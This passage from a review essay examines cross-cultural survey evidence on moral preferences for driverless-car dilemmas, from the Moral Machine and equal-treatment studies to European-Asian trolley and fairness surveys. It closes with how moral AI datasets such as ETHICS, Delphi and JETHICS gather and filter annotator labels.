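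They also argued against the second study using its own results. Its wording was less positive than the first study's, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the first study used British and American samples that roughly matched the population, the second used American online workers, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two. Still, drops of this size are a good reason not to treat any single percentage as the public's level of support for equality.

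A later experiment replaced "equally" with specific instructions. In November 2023, Paulo and colleagues, including Bigman, recruited 102 people through Prolific and gave each of them nine dilemmas. Three were about a child and an elderly person, three about a doctor and a homeless person, and three about a man and a woman. The first two answers in each dilemma named a victim, and the third gave a rule that ignored the personal feature. In one version the rule was to do nothing, in another to choose at random, and in the last to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

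Participants picked the impartial rule 76.1% of the time when it meant inaction, 67.0% when it meant random choice and 61.1% when it meant alternation. The feature mattered more than the rule did:

| Study | Third answer | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat both equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
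| Paulo and colleagues | Inaction, random choice or alternation | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The wording barely changes support for ignoring sex, but support for ignoring age falls by almost half, and in the last study the other 58.8% of answers favoured the child. The samples differ and 102 people is a small sample, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures. The last study also asked about status, and 73.5% of those answers were impartial.

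The missing word "kill" cannot explain the result for sex, because the alternation rule mentions killing twice, once for each victim. Even if every participant had chosen impartiality in the other two sex dilemmas, at least 68% must have chosen it in the dilemma with this rule to produce an average of 89.5%. But the critics of the equality option have a point about age, because many people who endorse treating the young and old equally seem to change their minds once they learn what the car would do.

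Awad and colleagues offered two possible explanations for such conflicts. People may have one stable set of preferences that each method captures differently, or their preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent because they have not yet settled on a view. The second explanation seems quite plausible for a question that few people had considered before they saw it on a website. If it is right, there may be no true percentage for a better survey to find.

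### The sliders

The reply also reported data that the original article had left out. After 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a slider for each of the nine preferences. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. A user who wanted to give neither priority could set the slider to the middle, and no wording made the middle sound kinder than the ends.

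More than 99% of the users who saw the sliders moved at least one, leaving a sample of 585,531 people. The most common final position was the midpoint for fitness, sex and status, but not for age, number of lives or lawfulness, where answers clearly favoured the young, the larger group and the lawful. Awad and colleagues concluded that the slider answers supported the Moral Machine's results on every preference except status, where visitors' clicks had favoured executives over homeless people.

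The two camps are closer on fitness, the nearest measure of appearance-based harm, than one would expect from their dispute. Users most often put the fitness slider at the midpoint, and Bigman and Gray found 88.8% support for ignoring fitness. The Moral Machine's positive AMCE for fitness is small, so it is compatible with both findings.

A peak at the midpoint means that more users stopped there than at any other single position, but on a continuous scale those users could still be a minority.

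The site also started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had happened to spare the fitter group in both fitness dilemmas would probably find the slider towards the fit end, and leaving it there would count as a preference for the fit. If they had split their choices, the slider might start near the middle, and they would count as favouring equality without moving it.

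Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found much the same pattern. This check was sensible, but it leaves out anyone who wanted equal treatment and did not move the slider because it was already in the right place. Between 190,862 and 581,496 people moved each slider, so about two-thirds of users left the least-used one where it was.

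It is also not entirely clear what users thought the sliders were for. The reply treats a slider's position as a statement of how much a feature *should* matter. But according to the original article by Awad and colleagues, users edited the summary of their decisions to report the "self-perceived importance" of each feature *in those decisions*. A user who moved the status slider to the middle may have been rejecting discrimination by status, or may have been saying, perhaps wrongly, that she hadn't discriminated. The first reading better fits the reply's interpretation of the status gap, that users have a bias they would not want a car to act on.

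### Mentioning the people who program the machine

The Moral Machine asks what a self-driving car should do, while Bigman and Gray asked what such cars should be *programmed* to do. Recent evidence suggests that this difference can matter. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. If nobody diverts it, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Diverting it will kill one miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four agents, assigned at random:

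| Agent | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot, with a note that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, deciding how to program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot about equally, but were less willing to sacrifice the one miner when the story mentioned the robot's programmers. The clearest effect was a 10.4-point drop in the share who thought the robot should divert the train when the story included its programmers (p = 0.008). Some other differences are less certain, such as the 4.8-point gap on the same question between the repairman and the robot with its programmers mentioned, which could easily be chance.

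Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in one emergency but object to making it a rule for all future cases, or they may object to giving a machine such decisions at all. The first would matter for equal treatment, because a person might save the child in a single picture and still oppose building every car to sacrifice the old. Applying the explanation to age is a guess, though, because the experiment set four lives against one and did not vary anyone's age, sex or appearance.

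The wording about programming cannot explain Bigman and Gray's main result, because both of their groups read it, but it does make their percentages harder to compare with the Moral Machine's. The mine train results also complicate this comparison. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done, and 43 said that it was permissible but should not be done. About one participant in eight would therefore count on different sides depending on which question a researcher reported.

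In an exploratory analysis, Chen and Xie also found that people who put more weight on equal treatment in general tended to be less willing to sacrifice the one miner. If this holds more widely, a weak preference for saving the larger group might sometimes come from a concern for equality. The finding can't safely be applied to Japan, which has the weakest such preference on the Moral Machine, because the participants were all in the United States and the researchers warn that their main result may not carry over to more collectivist cultures.

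### What Asian respondents have been offered

Bigman and Gray sampled only the United States and Britain. They acknowledge that moral preferences may vary across cultures, but say that their main criticism holds regardless, because a forced choice gives nobody a way to ask for equal treatment. They are right about the method, but the three studies do not show whether 97.9% of people in Seoul or Jakarta would also want a car to ignore sex.

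Before the attention checks, the British and American samples included 211 people classed as Asian. The published results do not separate their answers from those of other participants. Even if they did, the answers would not be a substitute for a survey in Asia, because these people lived in Britain and the United States.

No one seems to have published a counterpart of this experiment from an Asian country, although researchers have put other machine dilemmas to Asian respondents. Sui, in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China for yes-or-no answers. A "no" to a proposed sacrifice might come from a belief in equality, a reluctance to kill or a dislike of machines making the decision. Kim and Wang, in *Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas*, asked 1,500 adults in the United States,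 Hong Kong and China about cases in which a driver or a car had to protect either the passenger or a pedestrian. Such cases can show whose safety people put first, but not whether they want a machine to ignore age or body shape.

The Moral Machine's sliders are probably the closest thing to the missing evidence, since visitors from Asia could use them too. But the reply reports slider positions only for all users together. If users in China and Japan put the age slider at the midpoint more often than users in Germany did, that would somewhat support the equality interpretation of the Eastern cluster, though doubts would remain about where the sliders started and what they meant.

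A better test would randomly assign people within each country to a forced choice or to a version with an equal-treatment option. If a wish for equality explains Japan's weak preference for the young, a larger share of people should choose that option in Japan than in Germany. The researchers would also have to specify what the car does when someone chooses it, because the phrase "treat equally" may sound more attractive in one language than in another.

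## Studies that recruited European and Asian respondents

Several teams have compared people from Europe and Asia on questions such as whether to sacrifice one person for five, whom a driverless car should protect and what makes an algorithm's decisions fair. The best-supported difference is that Chinese respondents are less willing than Western ones to sacrifice one person for several. Views of fairness also vary by country, but not in a way that separates Europe from Asia. No team seems to have published an Asian version of Bigman and Gray's equal-treatment experiment, and no published study appears to compare the two continents directly on harm that depends on appearance or on how often people appeal to equality.

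### One life against five

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, in which a runaway trolley was about to kill five workers. In the Switch case, visitors could divert the trolley to another track, where it would kill one worker. Loop was similar, except that the one worker's body would stop the trolley before it reached the five. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

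Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 answers per case from each country. In all 42 countries, visitors accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% on average across countries), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). The researchers infer that this order has more to do with basic cognitive processes than with cultural norms. That is reasonable, although people who visit the same website already share some culture.

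The level of acceptance varied much more than the order did. Among the ten Asian countries and territories, acceptance was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China, with Taiwan and Japan just above China. Visitors from the United States accepted the sacrifice far more often than those from China or Japan, as earlier research had found. But acceptance in the United States was near the top of the Western range, while acceptance in China and Japan was near the bottom of the Eastern range. Awad and colleagues therefore warn that studies comparing only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

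The gap between China and the West also appears in a random sample, not only among the website's self-selected visitors. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites a 2012 survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, in which 81% of Americans but only 52% of Chinese respondents would divert the trolley. The figures for pushing the man were 39% and 22%. Russian respondents accepted the sacrifice about as often as Americans and more often than Chinese respondents, which is fairly good evidence of a gap between China and at least one partly European country.

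The website's 51% average for Footbridge is well above both survey figures. The 42-country team notes that acceptance has risen among younger people, and that the make-up of the sample may also have raised the website's average. Either way, the website's percentages are a poor estimate of what whole populations think.

The same team also looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, friends are hard to replace, so people may avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. There is evidence from Western countries that people have less trust in those who endorse the sacrifice. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Among Asian countries alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the reported p-values imply that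 these rest on only six countries, and the confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98.

If this explanation is right, a low score in China or Japan may partly reflect what people feel able to say. Visitors answered anonymously on a website, which should have reduced the pressure, but the researchers suggest that it can also change what people think.

### Recruiting in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected responses through 140 laboratories, many of which recruited from university participant pools. They examined two possible reasons why people object more to pushing the man than to diverting the trolley. The first is that pushing takes personal force, meaning that the agent uses their own muscles to kill him. The second is that the man's death is the means of saving the five, while the worker's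 death in Switch is a side effect. To separate these factors, the team repeated experiments by Greene and colleagues (2009) that varied them across versions of the story. Each participant read one version and rated how acceptable the action was on a scale from 1 to 9.

The researchers sorted countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. In all three, participants found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force. In the Western cluster, personal force also mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. The evidence for this second effect was inconclusive in the Eastern cluster.

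The statistics don't support reading that as a cultural difference. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the claim that an effect exists with how well they fit the claim that it doesn't. They treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect. The Eastern cluster's factor was 0.6, which is close enough to 1 that it hardly favours either claim.

The result also depends on which participants are included. The researchers excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who finished the survey from the main analysis, for reasons such as already knowing such dilemmas, failing an attention check or finding the material confusing. With everybody included, the evidence for the second effect became strong in the Eastern cluster too, but only for the trolley story, not for a parallel story about speedboats. More participants in the Eastern and Southern clusters than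 in the Western one had found the dilemmas confusing, and Bago and colleagues note that the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

The researchers also expected people in collectivistic countries to accept the sacrifice less often, but found no evidence that they did. This seems to conflict with the Moral Machine's correlation between individualism and sparing more lives. The two studies used different tasks and samples, so neither refutes the other, but collectivism now looks like a weaker explanation of Asian answers than it did from the website's data alone.

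### English and Chinese participants

The 2025 study compared 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. Each read four stories in which a runaway train threatened five people and the participant could either divert the train or push somebody in front of it. In half the stories, the people hit would die; in the other half, they would suffer severe but not life-changing injuries. For each story, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to act themselves, from 0 to 100.

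Both groups were more willing to divert the train than to push somebody. Both also rated the action's acceptability to other people higher than their own likelihood of doing it. Surprisingly, whether people would die or only be injured made no clear difference in either group.

Averaged over all the questions, English and Chinese participants did not differ significantly (p = 0.075). The groups differed in two narrower ways. Chinese participants were less likely to act than English ones, although the two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept (p = 0.042 for this pattern). Their reluctance was concentrated in the cases about diverting the train (p = 0.018). One sentence in the results section reverses the second finding, but the abstract and discussion both give it as stated here.

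These p-values are modest. The follow-up tests look much more convincing, with p-values below 0.001, but they have about 744 degrees of freedom in a study of 188 people. The researchers seem to have treated each person's four answers as if they came from four different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

The English and Chinese samples also differed in average age (40 and 27) and in the share of women (about half and two-thirds). The researchers found the English participants on Prolific, while about half of the Chinese recruits came through acquaintances of earlier participants. They say it is unclear how such differences could produce their results. They may be right, but they do not report an analysis that adjusts for age. The Chinese figures agree with the larger surveys but would be weaker evidence on their own.

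### Whom a driverless car should protect

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, used online surveys to compare views on driverless cars in Britain and Japan. They worried that people might refuse to buy cars that minimise total deaths, and that more people would then die in ordinary accidents. They conclude that the values relevant to programming cars seem to differ between the two countries, but that in both, letting owners choose an ethical setting would persuade the most people to adopt driverless cars.

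That conclusion is about whether people will adopt the cars, and it is hard to reconcile with a demand for equal treatment. If one owner chooses to protect pedestrians and another to protect passengers, a pedestrian's chance of survival depends on whose car is approaching. People may like having that choice when they buy a car and still object to the unequal risk as pedestrians.

Ono, Okazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safety priority choice and responsibility attribution in autonomous cars*, surveyed people in Japan, China and the United States. They asked whether respondents would set their own car to protect pedestrians or the driver first, and which kind of car they thought companies should produce. Asking both is useful because people may want others to drive a car that they would not choose for themselves. The results allow a comparison of two Asian countries, but the survey includes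 no European country, and its questions concern a person's role in the accident rather than age, sex or looks.

Of these studies, only Sui's survey in China asked about a rule that comes close to an idea of equal regard. Under this "Rawlsian" rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, a car chooses the action that makes the highest individual risk of death as low as possible. Suppose driving on gives each of five pedestrians a 90% chance of dying and the owner a 10% chance, while swerving gives each pedestrian a 10% chance and the owner an 80% chance. The car swerves, because 80% is lower than 90%. It would do the same for a single pedestrian, since the number of people at risk doesn't affect the choice.

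Of the 460 Chinese respondents, 58.3% said they would design a car to follow the Rawlsian rule, and 55.7% would sacrifice the few to save the many. But 83.9% would adopt a mixed rule, under which the car puts its owner first and saves the larger number only when choosing between pedestrians. The study had no European sample, so these figures cannot show whether Chinese people value equal regard more or less than Europeans do.

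### Fairness compared with other principles

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to choose between imaginary AI systems. The systems gave medical advice, assessed loans or taught students. Each had four of 11 ethical features, such as protecting privacy or being "designed to be fair in operation". Every participant made 11 choices between two systems.

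The researchers then estimated a weight for each feature. If V is the sum of the weights of a system's features, the model gives the chance of choosing system A over system B as:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The weight for justice and fairness was 0.223 among Germans and 0.141 among Chinese participants. If two systems shared three features, but A was also fair while B instead promoted solidarity (one of the least popular features), then by the formula about 56% of Germans and 53% of Chinese participants would choose A.

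The weight of fairness was significantly lower in China than the average for all participants, which suggests that fairness mattered less to Chinese participants. Fairness still had the highest weight of any feature in China, with transparency close behind. In Germany, fairness came just after privacy.

The two findings are compatible, because most of the Chinese weights were small. A weight in this kind of model depends both on how strongly people prefer a feature and on how consistently they choose. Careless clicking shrinks all the weights towards zero, as it does AMCEs. Carroll and colleagues found that preferences, consistency or both varied by country, but their test does not separate the two.

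Comparing weights within a country avoids part of the problem, because inconsistent answers shrink both weights. Fairness had almost twice the weight of privacy in China (0.141 against 0.076) but about the same weight in Germany. This is better evidence of a real difference in priorities than the lower Chinese weight for fairness, though the estimates are still imprecise.

The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their answers. The largest group, 47% of participants, cared little about any feature except responsibility, and Chinese participants were more likely than others to belong to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people in this group may trust institutions to supervise AI. Boredom could also explain their answers. The Chinese participants came from a different survey platform than the rest, so a difference in how carefully people answer on each platform could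 look like a difference between countries.

The experiment also does not show what participants meant by "fair". A loan applicant might think a fair bank ignores sex, or that it approves the same share of men and women.

### Four meanings of equal treatment

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States, matching each country's mix of ages and sexes. They explained four measures of fairness, then asked which one suited each of three situations: hiring for a sales company, awarding a school art prize and giving awards to employees.

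In this example, 100 men and 50 women apply for sales jobs. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women would be strong sellers, but the recruiter can't know this in advance. The table gives one outcome that satisfies each measure.

| Measure | Strong men hired (of 60) | Weak men hired (of 40) | Strong women hired (of 20) | Weak women hired (of 30) | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 | Number hired: 20 men, 20 women |
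| Demographic parity | 36 | 4 | 16 | 4 | Share of applicants hired: 40% |
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3 | Share of strong sellers hired: 50% |
| Equalised odds | 30 | 8 | 10 | 6 | Share of strong sellers hired (50%) and of weak sellers hired (20%) |

Equal opportunity protects only the strong sellers. In the table's example, it allows the company to hire half of the weak men but only a tenth of the weak women. Equalised odds rules this out by also requiring the company to hire equal shares of weak men and weak women.

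A recruiter cannot generally satisfy all four. Let *t* be the share of strong sellers whom the company hires and *f* the share of weak ones. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same for men and women. Sixty per cent of the men and 40% of the women are strong sellers, so adding demographic parity gives:

0.6*t* + 0.4*f* = 0.4*t* + 0.6*f*

This holds only if *t* = *f*, meaning the company would hire weak sellers as readily as strong ones and interviews would serve no purpose.

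Equalised odds was the most popular choice in China, quantitative parity in France, and equal opportunity in both Japan and the United States. Japan and the United States were relatively similar, while France and the United States differed noticeably. Sasaki and colleagues had instead expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States. Choices varied more by country than by sex or religion.

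The French result is the most striking, but also the least reliable. To exclude people who had not understood the explanations, the researchers kept only those who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. This left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. Each question had four possible answers, so someone guessing at random had about an 11% chance of passing. If everyone who didn't understand had guessed, roughly 100 of the 241 French respondents would have passed by luck, compared with about 65 of the 496 in Japan.

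Quantitative parity was also the first answer listed and the simplest to understand. Sasaki and colleagues admit that either fact might explain its popularity in France. They also suggest a cultural explanation, that French policies promoting gender balance in employment have made equal numbers a familiar idea. The data are insufficient to separate these explanations.

The final question made people pick a single measure, which may have exaggerated the differences between countries. When respondents rated each measure separately, those in every country tended to accept most of them, and French ratings hardly differed between the four measures. Only 30% to 40% of respondents picked the same measure in all three situations, so it would be wrong to say that the Japanese, for example, have one settled idea of equal treatment.

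The four measures describe the results of many decisions, so none of them is equivalent to feature-blindness, which concerns how a single decision is made. A recruiter who ignored sex and hired whoever interviewed best could violate all four. To hire equal numbers from 100 men and 50 women, he would almost certainly have to consider sex. If the French respondents answered sincerely, they support a kind of equality that conflicts with ignoring personal features. A French respondent who wants equal numbers in hiring may still want a car to ignore sex, but that would be a separate opinion.

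### The reasons people give

Knowing how people justify their verdicts would help resolve this ambiguity. The most relevant European and Asian evidence is a 2014 comparison of British and Chinese participants by Gold and colleagues, which the 2025 study cites. Chinese participants who would not divert the trolley most often said that they had no right to intervene.

Someone who holds this reason might let a car stay on course whatever the victims' age or sex, but the reason is not based on equality.

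The reason may not carry over well to machines, since a person who feels she has no right to pull a lever may not mind a machine doing so. If people in Asia generally applied it to driverless cars, the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster would probably have the strongest preference for staying on course, but the Western cluster has it. The comparison is rough because the Eastern cluster contains many countries besides China.

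South Korean drivers gave a wider range of reasons. *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* sorts their explanations into three themes. The first is responsibility for their own safety and that of their passengers, the second is justice, and the third is reasoning that changed with the circumstances and in which guilt played a large part. Here "justice" mainly means keeping casualties low and considering who was at fault, so treating every mention of it as an appeal to equality would seriously misrepresent the drivers' reasoning.

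Rhim, Lee and Lee (2020) set out to compare types of moral reasoning in South Korea and Canada, using qualitative and quantitative methods and starting with an exploratory stage. This approach is sensible because a questionnaire written in advance may omit reasons that matter in one of the countries. But Canada is not in Europe, so a difference between Koreans and Canadians may not hold between Koreans and Germans.

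Perhaps the clearest demand for feature-blindness from Asian respondents came in answers to the fairness survey's question about an art prize. A teacher suspects that students whose parents are artists get help at home, and respondents had to say how to treat these students and the others fairly. In Japan, many chose "adopt a different rule" instead of any of the four measures. Sasaki and colleagues gathered from the written explanations that these respondents thought a student's parents should not affect the award at all. However, the question was about a school prize, not a matter of life and death, and the researchers do not report how often respondents elsewhere gave the same reason.

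Bago and colleagues also asked participants to type a justification for their verdict in their native language. Coding these answers for appeals to equality would compare European and Asian reasons much more directly than any of the above. Coders would need a clear rule for cases where people invoke equality to support opposite verdicts.

Researchers can use Atari and colleagues' questionnaire to compare how much people in different countries value equality, but someone who scores high might still justify saving a child by saying that she has longer to live.

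### The large man on the bridge

Several of these studies include a person whose size puts him in danger, so their results could be mistaken for evidence about appearance. The man at risk in Footbridge is large, and the 2025 study also describes the possible victim as "a large person". If Chinese respondents push him less often than Americans do, they might seem more protective of large people.

The story can't support that conclusion. The man's size matters because it lets his body stop the trolley, not because of how he looks. Besides the victim's build, Footbridge differs from Switch in requiring a push and in using his death as a means. Chinese respondents are also less willing than Americans to divert the trolley in Switch, where nobody's size matters, so a general reluctance to sacrifice people could explain both results.

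To test whether the victim's appearance affects people's judgements, a researcher could have half of the participants read about pushing a large man and the other half about pushing a man of ordinary build with a very heavy backpack. If people in one country were more willing to push the large man, his body would be affecting their judgements for reasons other than its weight. The surveys of Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Western respondents did not make this comparison.

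The best current evidence covering both continents comes from the Moral Machine's dilemmas between fit and large characters, which do not separate looks from health. The cluster with the strongest preference for fit characters includes countries in both Europe and Asia. This does not support the claim that Asians in general care more or less about body shape than Europeans, nor does it show that they care equally.

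### Translation

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they judge trolley cases in a foreign language. A study that tested Chinese participants in English could therefore understate a real difference between China and the West. The 2025 study avoided this by using Mandarin, and Bago and colleagues included only native speakers of each survey's language.

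Translation can also change the meaning of a question. Researchers usually check for this as the Moral Machine's team did, by having a second person translate the text back into English. This method catches outright mistakes but can miss subtle shifts in meaning. For example, if a translator renders "fair" with a word that mostly suggests impartiality, the second translator might correctly turn it back into "fair". The two English versions would then match, even though respondents had read a narrower question.

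This matters most for abstract words, so it is a bigger worry for the fairness studies than for a trolley story. Even in English, the fairness survey's published questionnaire defines demographic parity in the same words as quantitative parity, apparently by mistake, although the example that follows is correct. If respondents saw the same text, some may have confused the two.

### Response style

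People also differ in how they use answer scales, whatever the question is about. Some choose the ends of a scale, some stay near the middle, and some agree with most statements. If these habits vary by country, they can look like moral differences between countries.

In a hypothetical survey with a scale from 1 to 7, Germans give an average of 7 to the statement that a car should treat everyone alike and 5 to the statement that it should protect the young. Japanese respondents give 5 and 4. Both groups put equal treatment first, and the Germans score both statements higher than the Japanese respondents do. The two groups may therefore hold exactly the same views, with the two-point difference on equal treatment arising because the Japanese respondents avoid high numbers.

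A common correction is to subtract each person's average answer. The Germans then score +1 and −1, and the Japanese +0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the spread of each person's answers would remove the remaining difference. But these corrections also remove real differences. If Germans did care more about both matters, the corrected scores would not show it.

In the 2025 results, Chinese participants gave clearly lower ratings than English participants for their own likelihood of acting, but not for what they thought others would accept. A general habit of giving lower numbers does not easily explain this, because it should have lowered both ratings about as much. A habit that affects only statements about oneself could still explain the pattern. For example, Chinese participants might be more reluctant to claim that they would take drastic action.

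Sui's survey used yes-or-no questions about three rules (the Rawlsian rule, sacrificing the few and the mixed rule). The average respondent said yes to almost two of them, although the rules often require different actions. Respondents may reasonably have found several rules tolerable, or some may have tended to say yes whatever the rule. A European survey in the same format could produce lower figures even if moral opinions were the same, because respondents there might be less inclined to say yes.

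Carroll and colleagues asked people to choose between two options, so respondents could not choose a neutral midpoint or agree with every statement. Inattention can still weaken the results, and the format may make people look more decided than they are.

### Differences within Europe and Asia

A study that recruits from one European and one Asian country cannot separate regional differences from national ones. If British and Japanese respondents disagree about driverless cars, the reason may be something about Japan that China and India do not share. To find out, researchers would need to add more countries rather than more respondents from Britain and Japan.

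The fairness survey shows how much the choice of countries can affect a study's conclusions. Results from France and Japan alone could have suggested that Europeans want equal numbers and Asians want equal chances for the qualified. That conclusion doesn't hold once China and the United States are included, because the most popular measure in Japan was also the most popular in the United States, but not in China.

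The 2025 study grouped people from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan as "Chinese" in its sample of 94, which is too small to compare the three. In the 42-country data, respondents from Hong Kong accepted the sacrifices more often than those from the mainland. European countries also varied, though less than Asian ones, with the highest acceptance in the Czech Republic and Britain and the lowest in Austria and Belarus. Comparing Austria with Vietnam might therefore show a much smaller gap than comparing Britain with China.

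## Moral datasets and the people who label them

Moral datasets usually merge the answers of different groups, which surveys keep separate so that researchers can compare them. Dataset makers collect thousands of short scenarios, pay annotators to judge them and store one label per scenario. Most of these scenarios are about everyday behaviour, not machine dilemmas, but anyone building a dataset about driverless cars would also have to decide whom to ask and which answers to keep. Those decisions can make regional differences impossible to find.

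### How a scenario gets its label

ETHICS, an early dataset that later projects reused and imitated, illustrates how moral datasets are usually built. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its more than 130,000 English examples on five subjects, including justice, duty and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense scenarios, Mechanical Turk workers described a narrator doing something clearly wrong, and then the same narrator doing something not clearly wrong. Several other workers labelled each scenario again, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement.

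Regional skew can enter a dataset when its scenarios are written, because people write about situations they know. The ETHICS workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the longer commonsense scenarios came from the online forum Reddit. A moral question that arises mainly in Indian or Japanese life would rarely get into such a dataset, whoever labelled the scenarios afterwards.

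The labelling instructions can also add skew. In one ETHICS task, workers ranked experiences by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. An Indian annotator who followed that instruction would report her idea of American tastes. In a task about impartiality, workers judged reasons for treating somebody differently. A reason counted as "reasonable" if they could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. Suppose a host usually serves guests in the order they arrive, but serves one man first because he is the oldest. Whether that sounds reasonable may depend on where the annotator grew up, and the stored label would not show this.

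Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write scenarios, and they saw many reference examples. Such tests keep out careless workers, but they can also keep out careful ones whose moral standards differ from the researchers'.

The last step in labelling is to combine the annotators' votes. Suppose five annotators label each scenario, four from the United States and one from India. If the four Americans agree and the Indian dissents, the majority overrules her, and 80% agreement makes the case look clear. If the Americans split evenly, the researchers may discard the scenario. In both cases, a dataset that stores only the final labels doesn't record how the Indian annotator answered.

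### Why agreement on clear cases says little about dilemmas

Hendrycks and colleagues also asked annotators in India to label some of the examples. The Indian annotators reportedly matched the existing labels on 93.9% of the short examples.

This is some evidence that online workers in India and North America share many basic moral judgements. But the researchers had chosen clear examples. They had avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and had dropped the scenarios on which their own annotators disagreed. In ETHICS, breaking into a building is simply wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

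In an invented example, a team starts with 1,000 scenarios. Nearly everybody in both countries agrees on 800 of them. On the other 200, 55% of Americans approve of the action but only 25% of Indians do. The team drops most of the 200 because the American annotators are almost evenly split, and Indian annotators then match nearly all the remaining labels. Because of this selection, the check would miss almost all of the disagreement, even though the two countries differ by 30 percentage points on a fifth of the original scenarios.

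Such a check can still detect cases that seem clear to Americans but not to Indians. The 6.1% of mismatches may include both such cases and mistakes. It would be useful to compare this figure with how often a new group of American annotators disagrees with the same labels.

This procedure removes cases like machine dilemmas. Moral Machine visitors split about three to one on age and more evenly on fitness, so a dataset that required 80% agreement would exclude the typical dilemma about either.

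### Delphi's claim to diverse labels

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues combined ETHICS with four other datasets to train Delphi, a language model that generates moral verdicts on situations users describe. They wrote that their sources represented diverse judgements from annotators "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background".

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, found no evidence for this claim. Delphi's makers had three Mechanical Turk workers check whether each of the model's judgements was plausible, and took the majority's answer as final. They published nothing about those workers' backgrounds. Where the source datasets did describe their annotators, most were white and lived in the United States. All five sources also drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population.

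Accepting workers "regardless of" background may be part of the problem, because it does not ensure that workers of many backgrounds take part.

Talat and colleagues object that nobody can check the claim that Delphi's moral judgements are diverse. They do not show that its annotators held similar views, and they acknowledge that demographic details are an imperfect guide to moral opinions. Delphi's makers conceded that the judgements mainly concern the English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century, which is hard to reconcile with calling the judgements diverse.

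### A Japanese version

Building a dataset in another country deals with part of this problem. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) followed the ETHICS method with workers from a Japanese platform and produced a dataset of 77,896 examples. One worker wrote each example and its label, and three or four others voted on whether the label was appropriate. The researchers dropped examples with split votes.

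An American worker would be unlikely to think of some of the entries. One is about throwing a stone into an offering box. Another, labelled unacceptable, describes a person singing a children's cartoon theme song at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony.

Takeshita and Rzepka measured agreement with a kappa score, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

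If checkers agree on 80% of examples and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For JETHICS, κ was 0.61 overall. It was higher for impartiality (0.78), where workers judged, for example, whether being left-handed is a good reason for making someone take the minutes. It was only 0.18 when workers chose which of two situations brings more happiness. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute this low agreement to the subjectivity of well-being, and argue that dropping the disputed examples protected the dataset's quality. Dropping them probably made the labels more consistent, but it also removed evidence that Japanese people disagree about what makes life go well.

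The checkers saw the proposed label before they voted. Any who tended to say yes would approve more labels, so the checkers may have appeared to agree more than if each had labelled the example independently.

The two datasets contain different examples, written by different people, so a researcher cannot compare their labels case by case. The high score for impartiality therefore does not show whether Japanese people care more or less about equal treatment than Americans do. Takeshita and Rzepka also warn that their labels may contain gender bias and do not fully represent Japanese morality.

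### Recording reasons and values

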